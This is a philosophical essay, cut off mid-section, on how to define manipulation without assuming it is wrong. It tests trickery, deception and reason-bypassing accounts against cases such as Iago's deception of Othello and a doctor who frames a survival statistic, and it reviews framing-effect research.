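# Defining manipulation without assuming that it is wrong

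## What the question is and how definitions of manipulation are tested

Manipulation is a way of influencing what other people believe, feel, want or do. Most people can readily give examples of it, but philosophers disagree about what the examples have in common. According to Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the word has had its psychological sense in English since at least 1828, but philosophers began to publish on its meaning only in the 1970s. Several practical disputes depend on what counts as manipulation. Medical ethicists widely hold that a patient who agrees to treatment under manipulation has not validly consented. Critics of advertising, online platforms and government "nudges" (small, non-coercive changes in how a choice is presented, meant to get people to choose better) often call them manipulative, and the critics' opponents deny it.

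The philosopher Robert Noggle gives a simple case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. He has tried giving her reasons, without success, and he is not willing to use force. He could instead charm her until she wants to please him, exaggerate the advantages of the choice he favours, make her feel guilty, nag her, or warn her that her friends will despise her. He could also make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting), or let her know that he will sulk if she goes her own way. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, though Noggle allows that the details matter. For example, making Tonya feel guilty about her plan may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral.

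The tactics differ. Gaslighting works badly on someone who notices it, whereas a sulk works only if the other person notices. Exaggeration distorts the facts, but nagging need not. Cohen adds flattery, leading questions, ignoring someone, and telling a small child that getting dressed quickly will prove she is grown up. Free-will theorists also apply the word "manipulation" to the wholesale reprogramming of a mind, which accounts of ordinary manipulation leave aside. Harrison (2015), reviewing the collection *Manipulation*, notes that its editors, Christian Coons and Michael Weber, thought such reprogramming closer to assault.

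### Neither rational persuasion nor coercion

Philosophers usually begin by distinguishing manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. In rational persuasion, the influencer offers reasons, evidence or arguments for the target to assess. In coercion, the influencer gets the target to comply by force, or by a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, illustrates both with people who want money from a woman named Valerie but do not manipulate her. Rick, a charity worker, explains the moral reasons for helping those in need. Cody tells her to hand over her money or lose her life.

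The definition of coercion needs the word "reasonable" because a coerced person nearly always has some alternative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Manipulation* that someone who faces a legal penalty can still pay the fine, go to jail or try to flee. Philosophers who write about coercion also commonly stipulate that mere disapproval and wheedling don't count as coercion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion. Irving's threat to sulk is therefore not coercion, since Tonya can put up with his sulking.

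Defining manipulation as every influence between argument and force would be far too broad, even though all of Irving's tactics fall there. The definition would include Cohen's examples of smiling at a clerk in the hope of better service and dressing smartly for a job interview, and Todd's example of wearing cologne on a date. It would also include an example from Noggle (1996), *Manipulative Actions*, in which someone describes the plight of starving children vividly so that a listener will feel it as strongly as it deserves. None of these people relies on argument alone or makes a threat, and few observers would say that any of them is manipulating anyone. Cohen also points out that "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a taunt, depending on the speaker's tone. Tone of voice is not an argument, so the definition would make nearly all conversation manipulation.

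### Murder, homicide and the moral verdict

Todd's discussion of cologne relies on his stated assumption that an adequate account of manipulation should exclude influence that people rightly regard as morally unproblematic. This assumption combines two questions that Noggle's encyclopedia entry separates, namely what manipulation is and how to recognise it, and when and why it is wrong. Explaining why manipulation is wrong requires some idea of what it is, but whether the definition must in turn depend on a moral judgement is disputed.

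A moralised definition of an act makes the act wrong by definition. Murder, in Allen Wood's example, is wrongful homicide, so to call a killing murder is already to judge it. Homicide has a non-moralised definition. It is the killing of one person by another, and an investigator can establish that it took place without deciding whether it was justified. A moralised definition of manipulation might be "wrongful influence other than coercion". A non-moralised definition picks out manipulation by features that an observer can establish before deciding whether the act is wrong.

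Wood argued for non-moralised terms in a 2014 essay, "Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the central passage. He thought moral argument should identify "objective facts about a situation that give us good reasons" to condemn or approve, rather than merely express approval and disapproval. He considered words such as "manipulation" more useful when they refer to those facts. He had similarly argued in *Exploitation* (1995) that exploitation is not unjust by definition.

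In a survey of the field in *Online manipulation*, the philosophers Jongepier and Klenk (2022) present two further considerations from Wood. First, if a politician at a rally silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of calling security to remove him, onlookers may well applaud. Second, "it can be manipulative" is an informative answer to the question of what is wrong with social media. If "manipulative" simply meant "influencing people wrongly", that answer would come close to just repeating that social media is wrong.

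The heckler argument is the weaker of the two. A defender of the moralised view can reply that manipulation is by definition only pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect, which other considerations can outweigh. Sunstein mentions a doctor who manipulates a patient to reduce a serious risk to her health. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, the doctor may be acting rightly on balance, but it would still have been better to get the same result by explaining the risk. The same could be true of the politician. The argument from explanation is harder to answer, but it also has a limit. "Cruel" is a word of condemnation, yet we learn something about why an act was wrong when we learn that it was cruel. We learn this from the descriptive part of the word's meaning, however, so anyone who wants the explanation needs that part spelled out on its own, as a non-moralised definition does.

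In everyday speech, when we say that Irving manipulated Tonya, we are normally criticising him, much as we praise him when we call him generous. So one objection to a definition that leaves out the criticism is that it seems to define something else. Pilots manipulate controls and scientists manipulate variables, but these examples do little to answer the objection, since the word may have a different sense there.

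A better reply is that a definition can explain why people criticize manipulation without saying that manipulation is wrong. The word "lie" shows how this can work. Sunstein quotes Arnold Isenberg's definition of a lie as, roughly, a statement that the speaker does not believe and intends someone else to believe. The definition does not mention wrongness. "Liar" is still an insult because people have good grounds for objecting to most lies, though most people also think that a householder may lie to an armed thief about where the money is. If manipulation likewise turns out to involve deceiving people or spoiling their reasoning, that is enough to explain its bad name. This reply shows that a theorist can define manipulation first and judge it later, as Sunstein recommends, though it does not prove that ordinary speakers use the word without judging. Even someone who thinks that all manipulation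 is wrong can work in this order. Noggle's 1996 paper defines manipulation first and then argues that it is always wrong.

This approach is particularly useful to political theorists, because they often disagree about who is in the right. Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, lists a candidate who misleads a voter about an opponent's record, a campaign operative who goes undercover to bait an opponent into recorded corruption, and a voter who misreports her preferences in a ranked ballot to get a better result. Readers will disagree about which of these acts are legitimate, but Whitfield claims they can still agree that the acts belong in the same category. Dowding and Oprea, in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, similarly give one set of conditions for manipulation and a further set of criteria for its morality.

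A non-moralised definition can still involve values. Many definitions mention false beliefs, bad reasons or unfitting emotions, and each of these phrases implies a failure to meet some standard. The standards are mostly not moral. In Noggle's 1996 account, a belief should be true, and a person should attend to it when it is relevant. A desire should agree with what the person believes there is reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. A student who makes an error in long division falls short of a standard without doing anything immoral, and someone who causes the error has not done wrong merely by causing it.

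Influence can also be wrong without being manipulative. Noggle imagines a racist who stirs up racial fears that he sincerely thinks are warranted. Noggle denies that this man is manipulating anyone, because he is not trying to lead his listeners away from what he takes to be the truth. The man's conduct may still be worse than that of a manipulator who only pretends to be racist. Many readers will resist this verdict, but it is coherent, and defining manipulation as wrongful influence would rule it out.

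### Testing a definition on cases

Most philosophers test a definition of manipulation by what Jongepier and Klenk call the method of cases. Someone proposes a set of conditions, and others look for a real or imagined case that the conditions classify wrongly. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases it shouldn't, as "any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion" covers wearing a smart suit to an interview. A definition is under-inclusive if it misses cases it should cover. For instance, "influence by deception" misses an example by Anne Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, in which a father thinks his daughter Janice should save her money instead of taking the holiday she has booked in Brazil. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels out of guilt, though she may have seen what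 he was doing.

Barnhill extends the method by comparing pairs of cases. In the companion case, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Her father spends the weekend telling her that this was wrong and that she should return the money, and she does so out of guilt. Barnhill counts the first weekend as manipulation but not the second. In another pair, a homeowner bakes biscuits before an open house because the smell will make buyers more inclined to bid, and a baker puts fresh biscuits by an open window because the smell will bring in passers-by. Barnhill judges that only the homeowner is manipulating anyone.

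Both cases in each pair use the same tactic, so a definition that names only the tactic, such as inducing guilt or using a pleasant smell, must get one of them wrong. The pairs also suggest where the difference lies. The smell gives passers-by information about what the baker sells but gives buyers none about the house. Guilt is a fitting response to embezzlement but not to a holiday. This judgement about guilt is partly moral, but it concerns Janice's conduct and not her father's, so it leaves open whether he did anything wrong.

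The method depends on verdicts about cases, and these vary. In a case that Todd adapts from Joel Rudinow, a man at a fork in the road deliberately sends travellers who ask for Pinsk to Minsk instead. Todd thinks the man dupes the travellers but does not manipulate them, whereas Noggle treats every lie as a form of manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk add that the verdicts in the literature may reflect the habits of philosophers from rich Western countries. Moral judgement can also affect a verdict, as when someone refuses to call cologne manipulation simply because it is harmless. Under a non-moralised definition, harmlessness is not evidence that something isn't manipulation, so a counterexample is strongest when it rests on some other difference, as Barnhill's pairs do. Even then, it may not refute the definition. Cohen expects any social concept to have vague edges and does not regard a failure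 to state exact conditions as a refutation. Missing an obvious case counts more against a definition than giving an odd answer about a disputed case such as Rudinow's.

### Reasons and motives

Some cases depend on the distinction between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone notices it. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act. In an example from Cohen, the two differ. David tells Dina that she should come to a party because people will be there who would be excellent professional contacts for her. This is true, and it is a good normative reason for her to go. But David tells her this because he is pursuing a friend of hers, who may come if Dina does. He also knows that Dina is interested in him, so her motivating reason for going may be David himself.

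David has said nothing false and given no bad advice, but Cohen still judges that he is acting manipulatively. If David had no such interest and Dina had asked him whether to go, Cohen would judge the same advice innocent. The philosopher Moti Gorin, whom Harrison quotes, describes rational persuasion as influence in which everything "links up": the influencer is moved by the reasons he believes support the act, his method points to those reasons, and the target responds to them. A definition of manipulation can place the fault at any of these points, and much of the disagreement is about which of them matter.

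### The main definitions

The leading proposals, in brief, are these:

- On the trickery account, manipulation is an attempt to induce a faulty belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention; deception, which means intentionally causing a false belief, is one form of it.
- On the view that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason, the influencer either does not engage the target's capacity to assess reasons or engages it and makes it work badly.
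- On the hidden influence account of Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, manipulation is influence that the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.
- On the pressure account, non-coercive pressure such as nagging or a threat to sulk is enough for manipulation, although there may be other kinds.
- On Gorin's reason-tracking account, manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to follow the reasons there are for the target to believe or act.
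- On Michael Klenk's indifference account, a manipulator does not care whether the method of influence reveals reasons to the target.
- On the Mistake Account of Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, all manipulation works by inducing a mistake in the target, and giving in to pressure against one's own better judgement is one such mistake.
- Felicia Ackerman and Cohen doubt that any list of conditions will fit every case, and Cohen proposes that acts are more or less manipulative according to how closely they resemble the clearest examples.

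## Deception and trickery, tested on Iago and Othello

Shakespeare's *Othello* contains an example of manipulation that hardly anyone disputes. Othello, a general serving Venice, has married Desdemona. His ensign Iago, who hates him, falsely convinces him that she is having an affair with his lieutenant, Cassio, and Othello kills her. Iago uses several methods, and they don't all work on the same part of Othello's mind, so the play is a good test of both the view that manipulation is deception and the broader trickery account.

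### What Iago does

Iago begins by pretending that he would rather not speak. He mutters that he doesn't like seeing Cassio leave Desdemona, and when Othello asks what he thinks, Iago only repeats the question. In the Folger Shakespeare Library's *Othello*, Othello complains that Iago echoes him as if there were "some monster" in Iago's thought. Othello believes that Iago is honest and weighs his words, so the pauses frighten him more. Without yet asserting anything about Desdemona, Iago has made Othello falsely believe that Iago knows something and is holding it back out of scruple. He has also frightened Othello and turned his attention to a subject that had not troubled him before.

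Iago also uses insinuation, as when he reminds Othello that Desdemona deceived her father when she married Othello. This is true, but it is very poor evidence that she is now deceiving her husband. Noggle calls facts of this sort red herrings, and thinks they are among Iago's favourite tricks. The reminder draws Othello's attention to the wrong things, and he later forms a false belief because he keeps dwelling on them.

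Iago's use of the handkerchief is more straightforwardly deceptive. Desdemona drops a handkerchief that Othello gave her, and Iago's wife Emilia picks it up. Iago takes it from Emilia to leave in Cassio's lodging, so that Othello will believe Desdemona gave it to Cassio. Noggle writes that Iago convinces Othello of the affair without lying outright. This is true of the early part of the scene, but Iago later lies when he tells Othello that he has seen Cassio wipe his beard with the handkerchief.

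A handkerchief is weak evidence of adultery, but Iago knows it will be enough because Othello is jealous. In the 1623 text in the Bodleian Libraries' *The Bodleian First Folio*, he remarks that jealous people treat the lightest trifles as if they were proofs from scripture, and adds that his "poison" is already changing Othello. Othello's first suspicions made him jealous, and his jealousy makes him readier to accept further false beliefs. Once Othello is certain of the affair, Iago urges him to strangle Desdemona in the bed that she has supposedly dishonoured. This suggestion appeals to Othello's anger without adding to what he believes she has done.

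### Goodin's two questions

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980) that manipulation is inherently deceptive. Under his test, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interference is manipulative if it is deceptive and contrary to the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning what one would presume they want. The planted handkerchief meets both conditions, because Othello forms a false belief and nobody would presume that he wants to kill a faithful wife. Iago's feigned reluctance also meets the test, since it deceives Othello about Iago's motives.

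The incitement to murder is harder for Goodin. Suppose that Desdemona really had been unfaithful and that Othello had found out for himself. Iago, who wants to ruin him, works on his grief until it becomes murderous rage. Iago has not misled Othello about anything that happened, but still seems to be manipulating him. Goodin could reply that Othello now has a false belief about what infidelity deserves. That reply stretches "deception" to cover almost any unwarranted attitude, and it still misses some cases. Noggle imagines a couple, Jack and Jill, who are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is anxious because her employer may be planning lay-offs. Jack reminds her of this so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. The reminder is accurate and Jill's worry may be reasonable, but Jack has brought it into a decision to which it is irrelevant.

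The philosopher Radim Bělohrad offers a different defence of the view that all manipulation is deceptive. He argues that manipulators always conceal their intentions and so deceive their targets about the manipulators' state of mind. In *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, Cohen (2023) responds with cases in which nothing is hidden from the target. In one, Dan feels too lazy to do a maths problem, so he tells John, who is proud of his ability, that he is sure John could solve it in no time. John knows that flattery is his weak spot, but it still works.

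Bělohrad classes open influence of this kind as coercion. Cohen replies that, if Bělohrad were right, an adulterer could escape all blame by showing that someone had openly seduced him. The reply is convincing. John faces no threat and could easily refuse, so he is not coerced in any ordinary sense of the word.

Cohen also argues that a manipulator can hide her intention without deceiving anyone. Isaac, who used to take pride in his carpentry, feels worthless after a stroke. His neighbour Nicole needs a shelf and asks for his help instead of going to the shop, because she wants to restore his confidence. Isaac wrongly thinks she is asking because she needs his help. Cohen considers this manipulation but not deception, since Nicole does need a shelf and has no duty to announce her motives. This example is less secure than John's because Nicole means Isaac to misunderstand her. If deception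 is just causing a false belief intentionally, she does deceive him, even though she does it out of kindness.

### Leading someone astray

The trickery account treats deception as one form of trickery. In Noggle's 1996 version, acting manipulatively means trying to lead someone astray. He pictures belief, desire and emotion as three levers, each with an ideal setting, and the manipulator tries to move a lever away from that setting. Few people's attitudes are ideal to begin with, so he specifies that the manipulator tries to make them even less ideal.

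This definition covers everything that Iago does. His lie about Cassio's beard aims at a false belief, and his remark about Desdemona's father draws attention to an irrelevant fact. Othello's jealousy is unfitting because it rests on a falsehood. In the altered story, in which Desdemona has been unfaithful, his rage is unfitting even though his beliefs about her conduct are true. Noggle gives a milder example of unfitting emotion. Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. A little disappointment would be appropriate, but Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her.

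The norm for desire extends the account to temptation, which need not involve any false belief. In Noggle's example, Satan tempts Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, by reminding him that he is hungry and could turn stones into bread. Both statements are true in the story, but Satan is trying to make Christ want most strongly something that he believes he has less reason to do. Noggle also mentions a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Their conditioning gave him a desire to move without giving him any belief that he had a reason to.

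For Noggle, whether influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which the influencer means to move the target, not on the technique. If a psychologist uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with what the patient already believes he has reason to do, Noggle calls it therapy. He therefore rejects any definition that just lists manipulative techniques.

Claudia Mills had proposed a narrower definition a year earlier, in "Politics and Manipulation" (1995). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thought a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. Iago's use of the handkerchief fits this definition exactly. So does his incitement to murder, because he presents the killing as a kind of justice and Othello accepts it as that. Noggle agrees that his account and Mills's are nearly parallel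 on belief, but he objects that some manipulators don't offer reasons at all. Skinner's students gave him no argument for lecturing from the hallway, and Jack does not claim that the lay-offs are a reason to visit his parents. These seem to be cases of manipulation, and if they are, Mills's definition is too narrow.

### Barnhill's clause about self-interest

Barnhill thinks Noggle's account is nearly right but too broad, and she uses cases to narrow it. A father who secretly gives his daughter the drug ecstasy to make her more agreeable impairs her emotions and deliberation, but Barnhill does not count this as manipulation. She therefore requires the influence to act directly on beliefs, desires or emotions. She also excludes intimidation, such as when a stranger at a clearance sale glares at a shopper until she lets go of a coat. She excludes plain lying too, and admits that these exclusions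 may look ad hoc.

Barnhill's main change concerns the target's self-interest. In one of her several fictional cases about President George W. Bush, Bush is unsure whether to approve torture and invade Iraq. His adviser Karl Rove tells him that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected, and Bush approves the policies for that reason. Rove knows that Bush is being far too selfish and feels too little compassion. Noggle's definition implies that Rove manipulated Bush, but Barnhill thinks Rove only gave him advice. In a companion case, Vice President Dick Cheney gets the same result by flattering Bush's image of himself as a cowboy, which Barnhill counts as manipulation.

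Barnhill concludes that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals in ways that typically don't serve their self-interest, or probably don't in the circumstances. She says "typically" to cover cases like that of a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. The medicine is good for him, but Barnhill still thinks the nurse manipulates him. She mentions the circumstances to cover an adviser who secretly works for Bush's opponent. The adviser provokes Bush's competitive malice, which usually serves Bush well, knowing that voters will see it and turn away from him.

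The definition remains non-moralised even with this clause. Harming people's interests is a common reason for calling an act wrong, but an observer can ask whether jealousy tends to serve a man's interests without deciding whether the person who provoked it acted wrongly. Barnhill's verdicts also do not match moral condemnation. Rove's advice helps to start a war and is not manipulation, while the nurse's flirting is manipulation and few people would blame her for it. The definition does depend on a disputed idea of what is good for a person. If Plato was right that injustice harms the unjust man himself, Rove's advice is not in Bush's interest and so counts as manipulation.

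The clause may also be unnecessary. The Rove and Cheney cases differ in more than one way. Rove tells Bush something true about the likely result of his decision, while Cheney plays on Bush's insecurity, and that difference alone might explain why only Rove seems to be giving advice. A better test would be an adviser who uses flattery to make a generous client greedy, telling her that someone so clever deserves to keep all she earns. She ends up richer and more selfish. This looks like manipulation, although her greed may well serve her interests. To count it as manipulation, Barnhill would have to say that the fault lies in the client's vanity, not her greed.

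### Whose standards count

All these definitions refer to ideals or to bad reasons, and people disagree about which emotions are fitting and which facts are relevant. Noggle considers using the correct standard, the target's or the influencer's, and chooses the influencer's. One of his reasons is a parallel with lying, since someone who says something false but sincerely believes it is not a liar. The other is that people should be able to tell whether they are acting manipulatively, but they may not know what is really appropriate or what the target thinks is appropriate.

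This is why Noggle does not regard his sincere racist as a manipulator. The same question arises for a sincere Iago, who believes that Desdemona is unfaithful and that a wronged husband ought to be furious. He drops the same hints and goads Othello in the same way. By the influencer's standard he is not manipulating Othello, because he thinks he is leading him towards the truth and a fitting emotion. Planting the handkerchief would still be manipulation, since he would know that Desdemona never gave it to Cassio. By the correct standard, which the philosopher Jason Hanna defends, the hints and the goading are manipulation too, because they leave Othello with the same false belief and unwarranted rage that the real Iago gives him.

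According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. Her own draft specified the manipulator's ideals, but the definition she published in 2014 mentions only "ideals".

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, argues that the influencer's standard gives the wrong results for people with a warped view of others. He describes a racist school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group to make her afraid, and who sincerely thinks that fear is the right emotion for someone in her position. On Noggle's account, he is probably not manipulating her. Werner's extreme case is Egon, who believes that other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. However much Egon deceives people and plays on their emotions for his own benefit, he never leads them away from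 what he considers ideal for them. On this account, the more self-centred people are, the less they manipulate, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

Werner thinks cases of the opposite kind are even stronger evidence. Suppose that the principal, out of professional habit, is for once helpful and informative to the student, although he still thinks she would be better off uneducated. He is moving her away from what he considers her ideal state, so the definition seems to imply that he manipulates her by treating her well. Noggle can reply that manipulation requires an attempt to lead someone astray, and a man acting out of habit isn't attempting that, even if he disapproves of the result. Egon is a more serious problem because he acts with full intention.

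Noggle might say that Egon's convenience is not really an ideal for other people. Werner anticipates this reply and answers that we can only tell whether a belief is about what is good for the student, rather than about the principal's own wish for power, by judging how plausible it is as an account of her good. The influencer's standard was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

Werner adds that the standard gives too little guidance even to a conscientious person who looks into her own heart, as Noggle recommends. She has to ask what she herself considers ideal for the other person. If she imagines herself in his place with her own values, she may ignore what he needs. If she also imagines having his values, she is using his standard instead of her own.

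The correct standard has difficulties too. Werner notes that it would count someone as a manipulator for encouraging an attitude that both people, after careful reflection, sincerely consider ideal. There may also be no fact about exactly how angry Othello should be. Werner finds mixed accounts such as Barnhill's more promising, but thinks they must still explain what self-interest is and why a combined standard makes moral sense.

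Neither standard requires a moral verdict on the influencer, but they need different evidence. An observer applying the influencer's standard has to find out what the influencer believed was appropriate for the other person, which Noggle concedes is very difficult in practice. An observer applying the correct standard can examine the influence and its effects, but has to defend a view about which beliefs and emotions are warranted.

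### Whether every deception is manipulation

On Noggle's account, every lie is manipulative because it aims at a false belief. Whether this is right depends partly on what deception is. Cohen (2018), in *Manipulation and Deception*, rejects the usual definition, intentionally causing a false belief, because someone could do that by stimulating a person's brain. He thinks deceiving people means convincing them of a falsehood. A deceiver gives the target false information to judge from, whereas a manipulator who misleads without deceiving impairs the target's judgement itself.

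Cohen's main example is a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, falsely, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange pills, which contain the same drug. The company intends this, but Cohen denies that it deceives anyone, because a colour is neither true nor false. He contrasts this with Kant's example of someone who packs a suitcase in plain view to make others think he is about to travel. By convention, packing conveys a message, and here the message is false. Cohen also describes two shops with identical terms and accurate notices. One announces a three per cent surcharge for credit cards, and the other announces a discount for cash, expecting customers to conclude that it is the cheaper shop.

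Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville draw the boundary differently. As Cohen reports in the later paper, they hold that deception is the covert kind of manipulation. They rely on deception under uncertainty, in which the deceiver cannot count on the target's trust, as in a double bluff. A smuggler truthfully tells a suspicious guard which road he will take, expecting the guard to assume that he is lying and watch the other road. The smuggler has said nothing false and has used the guard's reasoning without impairing it, but he has surely deceived the guard. Cohen accepts that some double bluffs are deceptions, but leaves open what distinguishes them from the rest.

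Krstić returned to the subject in a 2024 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites as a critique of Cohen. He rejects the argument that an influence is not deceptive because it compromises the victim's reasoning. Iago's use of the handkerchief supports Krstić's view. The handkerchief is false evidence that convinces Othello only because jealousy has already spoiled his judgement, but it would be strange to conclude that Iago therefore did not deceive him.

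In 2018 Cohen leaned towards treating deception as a subset of manipulation, but by 2023 he thought the two only partly overlap. One of his examples is Larry, who invents beautiful false stories for unsuspecting listeners without caring what effect they have. Cohen regards this as deception without manipulation because Larry does not intend to influence anyone. Under the usual definition of deception, however, Larry does not deceive anyone, since he does not intend to cause a false belief.

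The other example does not depend on how one defines deception. Smith wakes up in a bad mood, and a passer-by asks him whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer but snaps "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. Cohen thinks that this is a lie but not manipulation. A manipulator considers how the target thinks and gives the target a part in some scheme, whereas Smith gives the passer-by no thought. Cohen admits that this isn't decisive proof.

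A defender of the trickery account can borrow a reply from Barnhill, even though she excludes lying herself. She suggests that the core concept of manipulation may include lying, and that people seldom call a lie manipulation because lying is common enough to have its own name. Calling a square a rectangle is odd in the same way, though it is true. Likewise, "manipulation" would be an odd word for what Smith did, but it might still be accurate. This dispute doesn't affect the case of Iago, who studies Othello closely and gives nearly everyone a part in his scheme.

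### Kindness, charm and nagging

Paternalistic manipulation is awkward for the trickery account because the target may end up better off. Leading someone astray suggests leading them somewhere bad, but the nurse in Barnhill's example flirts with her patient to get him to take medicine he should take. Under Noggle's definition, whether she manipulates him depends on what he believes. If he already believes he ought to take the medicine and is just being stubborn, her flirting brings his desire into line with his judgement, much like the psychologist's therapy. If he doesn't believe this, he takes the medicine to please her, which is a poor reason, so she has led his motives astray even though the medicine protects his heart. The account can handle such cases only if it assesses the patient's motives separately from his health, and even then it implies that some nurses Barnhill would call manipulative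 are not.

Charm raises a different difficulty. Cohen describes drug companies sending attractive sales representatives to doctors. The doctors know exactly what the representatives want, but the friendly attention still influences what they prescribe. A trickery theorist can explain this case, since a pleasant conversation is no reason to prescribe a drug. Irving's charm is harder to explain. If Tonya comes to like him and wants to please him, her desire is not obviously faulty, because people have some reason to please those they like. The theorist would have to show that Irving doesn't deserve her liking, or that she gives it too much weight.

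Open nagging is the clearest problem. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day conceals nothing, and his parents may rightly decide that it is worth buying the phone to get some peace. In his 1996 paper, Noggle treats the related case of sulking as an attempt to make one's own preferences seem more important than they are. That would explain parents who come to overrate the teenager's need for a phone. Parents who give in while still thinking that they ought to refuse fall short of Noggle's norm for desire, much like someone who yields to temptation, and his later theory holds that all manipulative pressure works this way. Neither explanation covers parents who are right that peace is worth buying the phone.

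## Bypassing or subverting reason, tested on a doctor's choice of statistics

Trickery accounts define manipulation by the faulty state that an influencer tries to induce. Other accounts focus on whether the influence bypasses or subverts the target's reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, says the dominant view among philosophers is that all manipulation does one or the other, and he argues that this view is false. One of his main cases involves a doctor who gives a patient a true statistic.

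### Dr Rasmussin and Ms Jackson

Ms Jackson is ninety years old, and her doctor, Dr Rasmussin, thinks she has at most six months to live. An expensive and scarce treatment could cure one of her ailments, which is not life-threatening. Dr Rasmussin believes the treatment would be futile, because Ms Jackson will probably die before she benefits, and a younger or healthier patient would have to go without. Ms Jackson insists on having it. She thinks nothing that might improve her health or lengthen her life is futile.

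Dr Rasmussin has already decided not to provide the treatment, but he doesn't want to hurt his patient by explaining why. He could tell her that 90 per cent of patients who have it survive. Instead he tells her, just as truthfully, that 10 per cent do not. She decides that the treatment is too risky and declines it.

Gorin assumes that Ms Jackson would have kept demanding the treatment if she had heard the survival rate, and judges that Dr Rasmussin manipulated her. He leaves open whether the doctor acted wrongly. Gorin mentions in a note that Ms Jackson does not really refuse anything, since the doctor was never going to treat her. The doctor lets her think that she has a choice, and some readers may feel that this pretence is what makes his conduct manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version without the pretence, in which a surgeon picks whichever figure will lead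 the patient to the decision the surgeon thinks best.

### How well the framing effect holds up

Both doctors rely on a framing effect, which is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same options in a different but equivalent way. In the classic medical study, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some respondents read how many patients out of 100 survive each treatment, and others read how many die.

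| | Surgery | Radiation therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment, at one year, at five years | 90, 68, 34 | 100, 77, 22 |
| Dead after treatment, by one year, by five years | 10, 32, 66 | 0, 23, 78 |

The two rows contain the same information, but Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18 per cent of 247 respondents chose radiation after reading about survival, against 44 per cent of 336 after reading about deaths. The wording affected experienced physicians as much as patients. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10 per cent to zero seems a bigger gain than raising the survival rate from 90 to 100 per cent. They regard the shift as irrational because it violates invariance, the principle that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if a person would recognise on reflection that they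 present the same problem.

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, replicated this effect and found a way to remove it. In their first experiment, with 150 students in Milan, 81.3 per cent chose surgery after reading about survival and only 20 per cent after reading about deaths. Students of medicine and statistics shifted too. Several participants complained that the figures for deaths made no sense. They had added 10, 32 and 66 and got 108 deaths among 100 patients, not realising that the 66 included the earlier deaths.

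For their second experiment, with 180 students, Macchi and Zulato wrote a clearer version, in which 10 patients die during surgery, 22 more by one year and 34 more by five years. With this wording, 71.1 per cent chose surgery after reading about deaths and 73.3 per cent after reading about survival. With the original wording, the figures were 22.2 and 64.4 per cent. Much of the framing effect therefore seems to come from misreading the numbers rather than from an irrational response to the mention of death.

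Dr Rasmussin gives a single figure, with nothing to add up, so the lung cancer study is poor evidence that his method would work. A survey in Geneva is closer to his case. According to I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), researchers wrote to every doctor in the city and to 1,121 people who had recently been in hospital, and more than half of each group replied. The respondents read about a hypothetical trial of a new drug. Some saw survival rates of 96 per cent on the new drug and 94 per cent on the old one, and others saw the corresponding death rates. Framing biased doctors and patients to a similar degree. Respondents who saw several formats together made the most accurate judgements.

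The effect therefore also occurs with simple figures, though its size depends heavily on the task. The people in Geneva were judging an imaginary drug, whereas Ms Jackson has firm views about her own treatment, so it is uncertain how often a real patient like her would change her mind. Gorin's argument requires only that some patients would do so.

Gigerenzer (2014) raises a more basic challenge, doubting that people make a mistake when they respond to a frame. A doctor can signal that he favours surgery by quoting the survival rate, or that he doesn't by quoting the death rate. Doctors may prefer such hints to open recommendations, for instance because they fear litigation. A patient who takes the hint is using evidence about what her doctor thinks.

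On this reading, Ms Jackson would be right that Dr Rasmussin is against the treatment but wrong about his reason. She would think he was warning her of a danger, when he believes the treatment would be wasted on her. Her reasoning would be sound, and he would have tricked her. Gorin's use of the case therefore works only if the wording itself sways her and she does not take it as advice.

### Complete bypassing

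To test the dominant view, Gorin first defines the rational capacities. They let people use basic logic to check and revise their beliefs, and judge their options by their own beliefs, values and preferences. They also let people adjust those attitudes when they get new information, and act on their judgement of what they have most reason to do.

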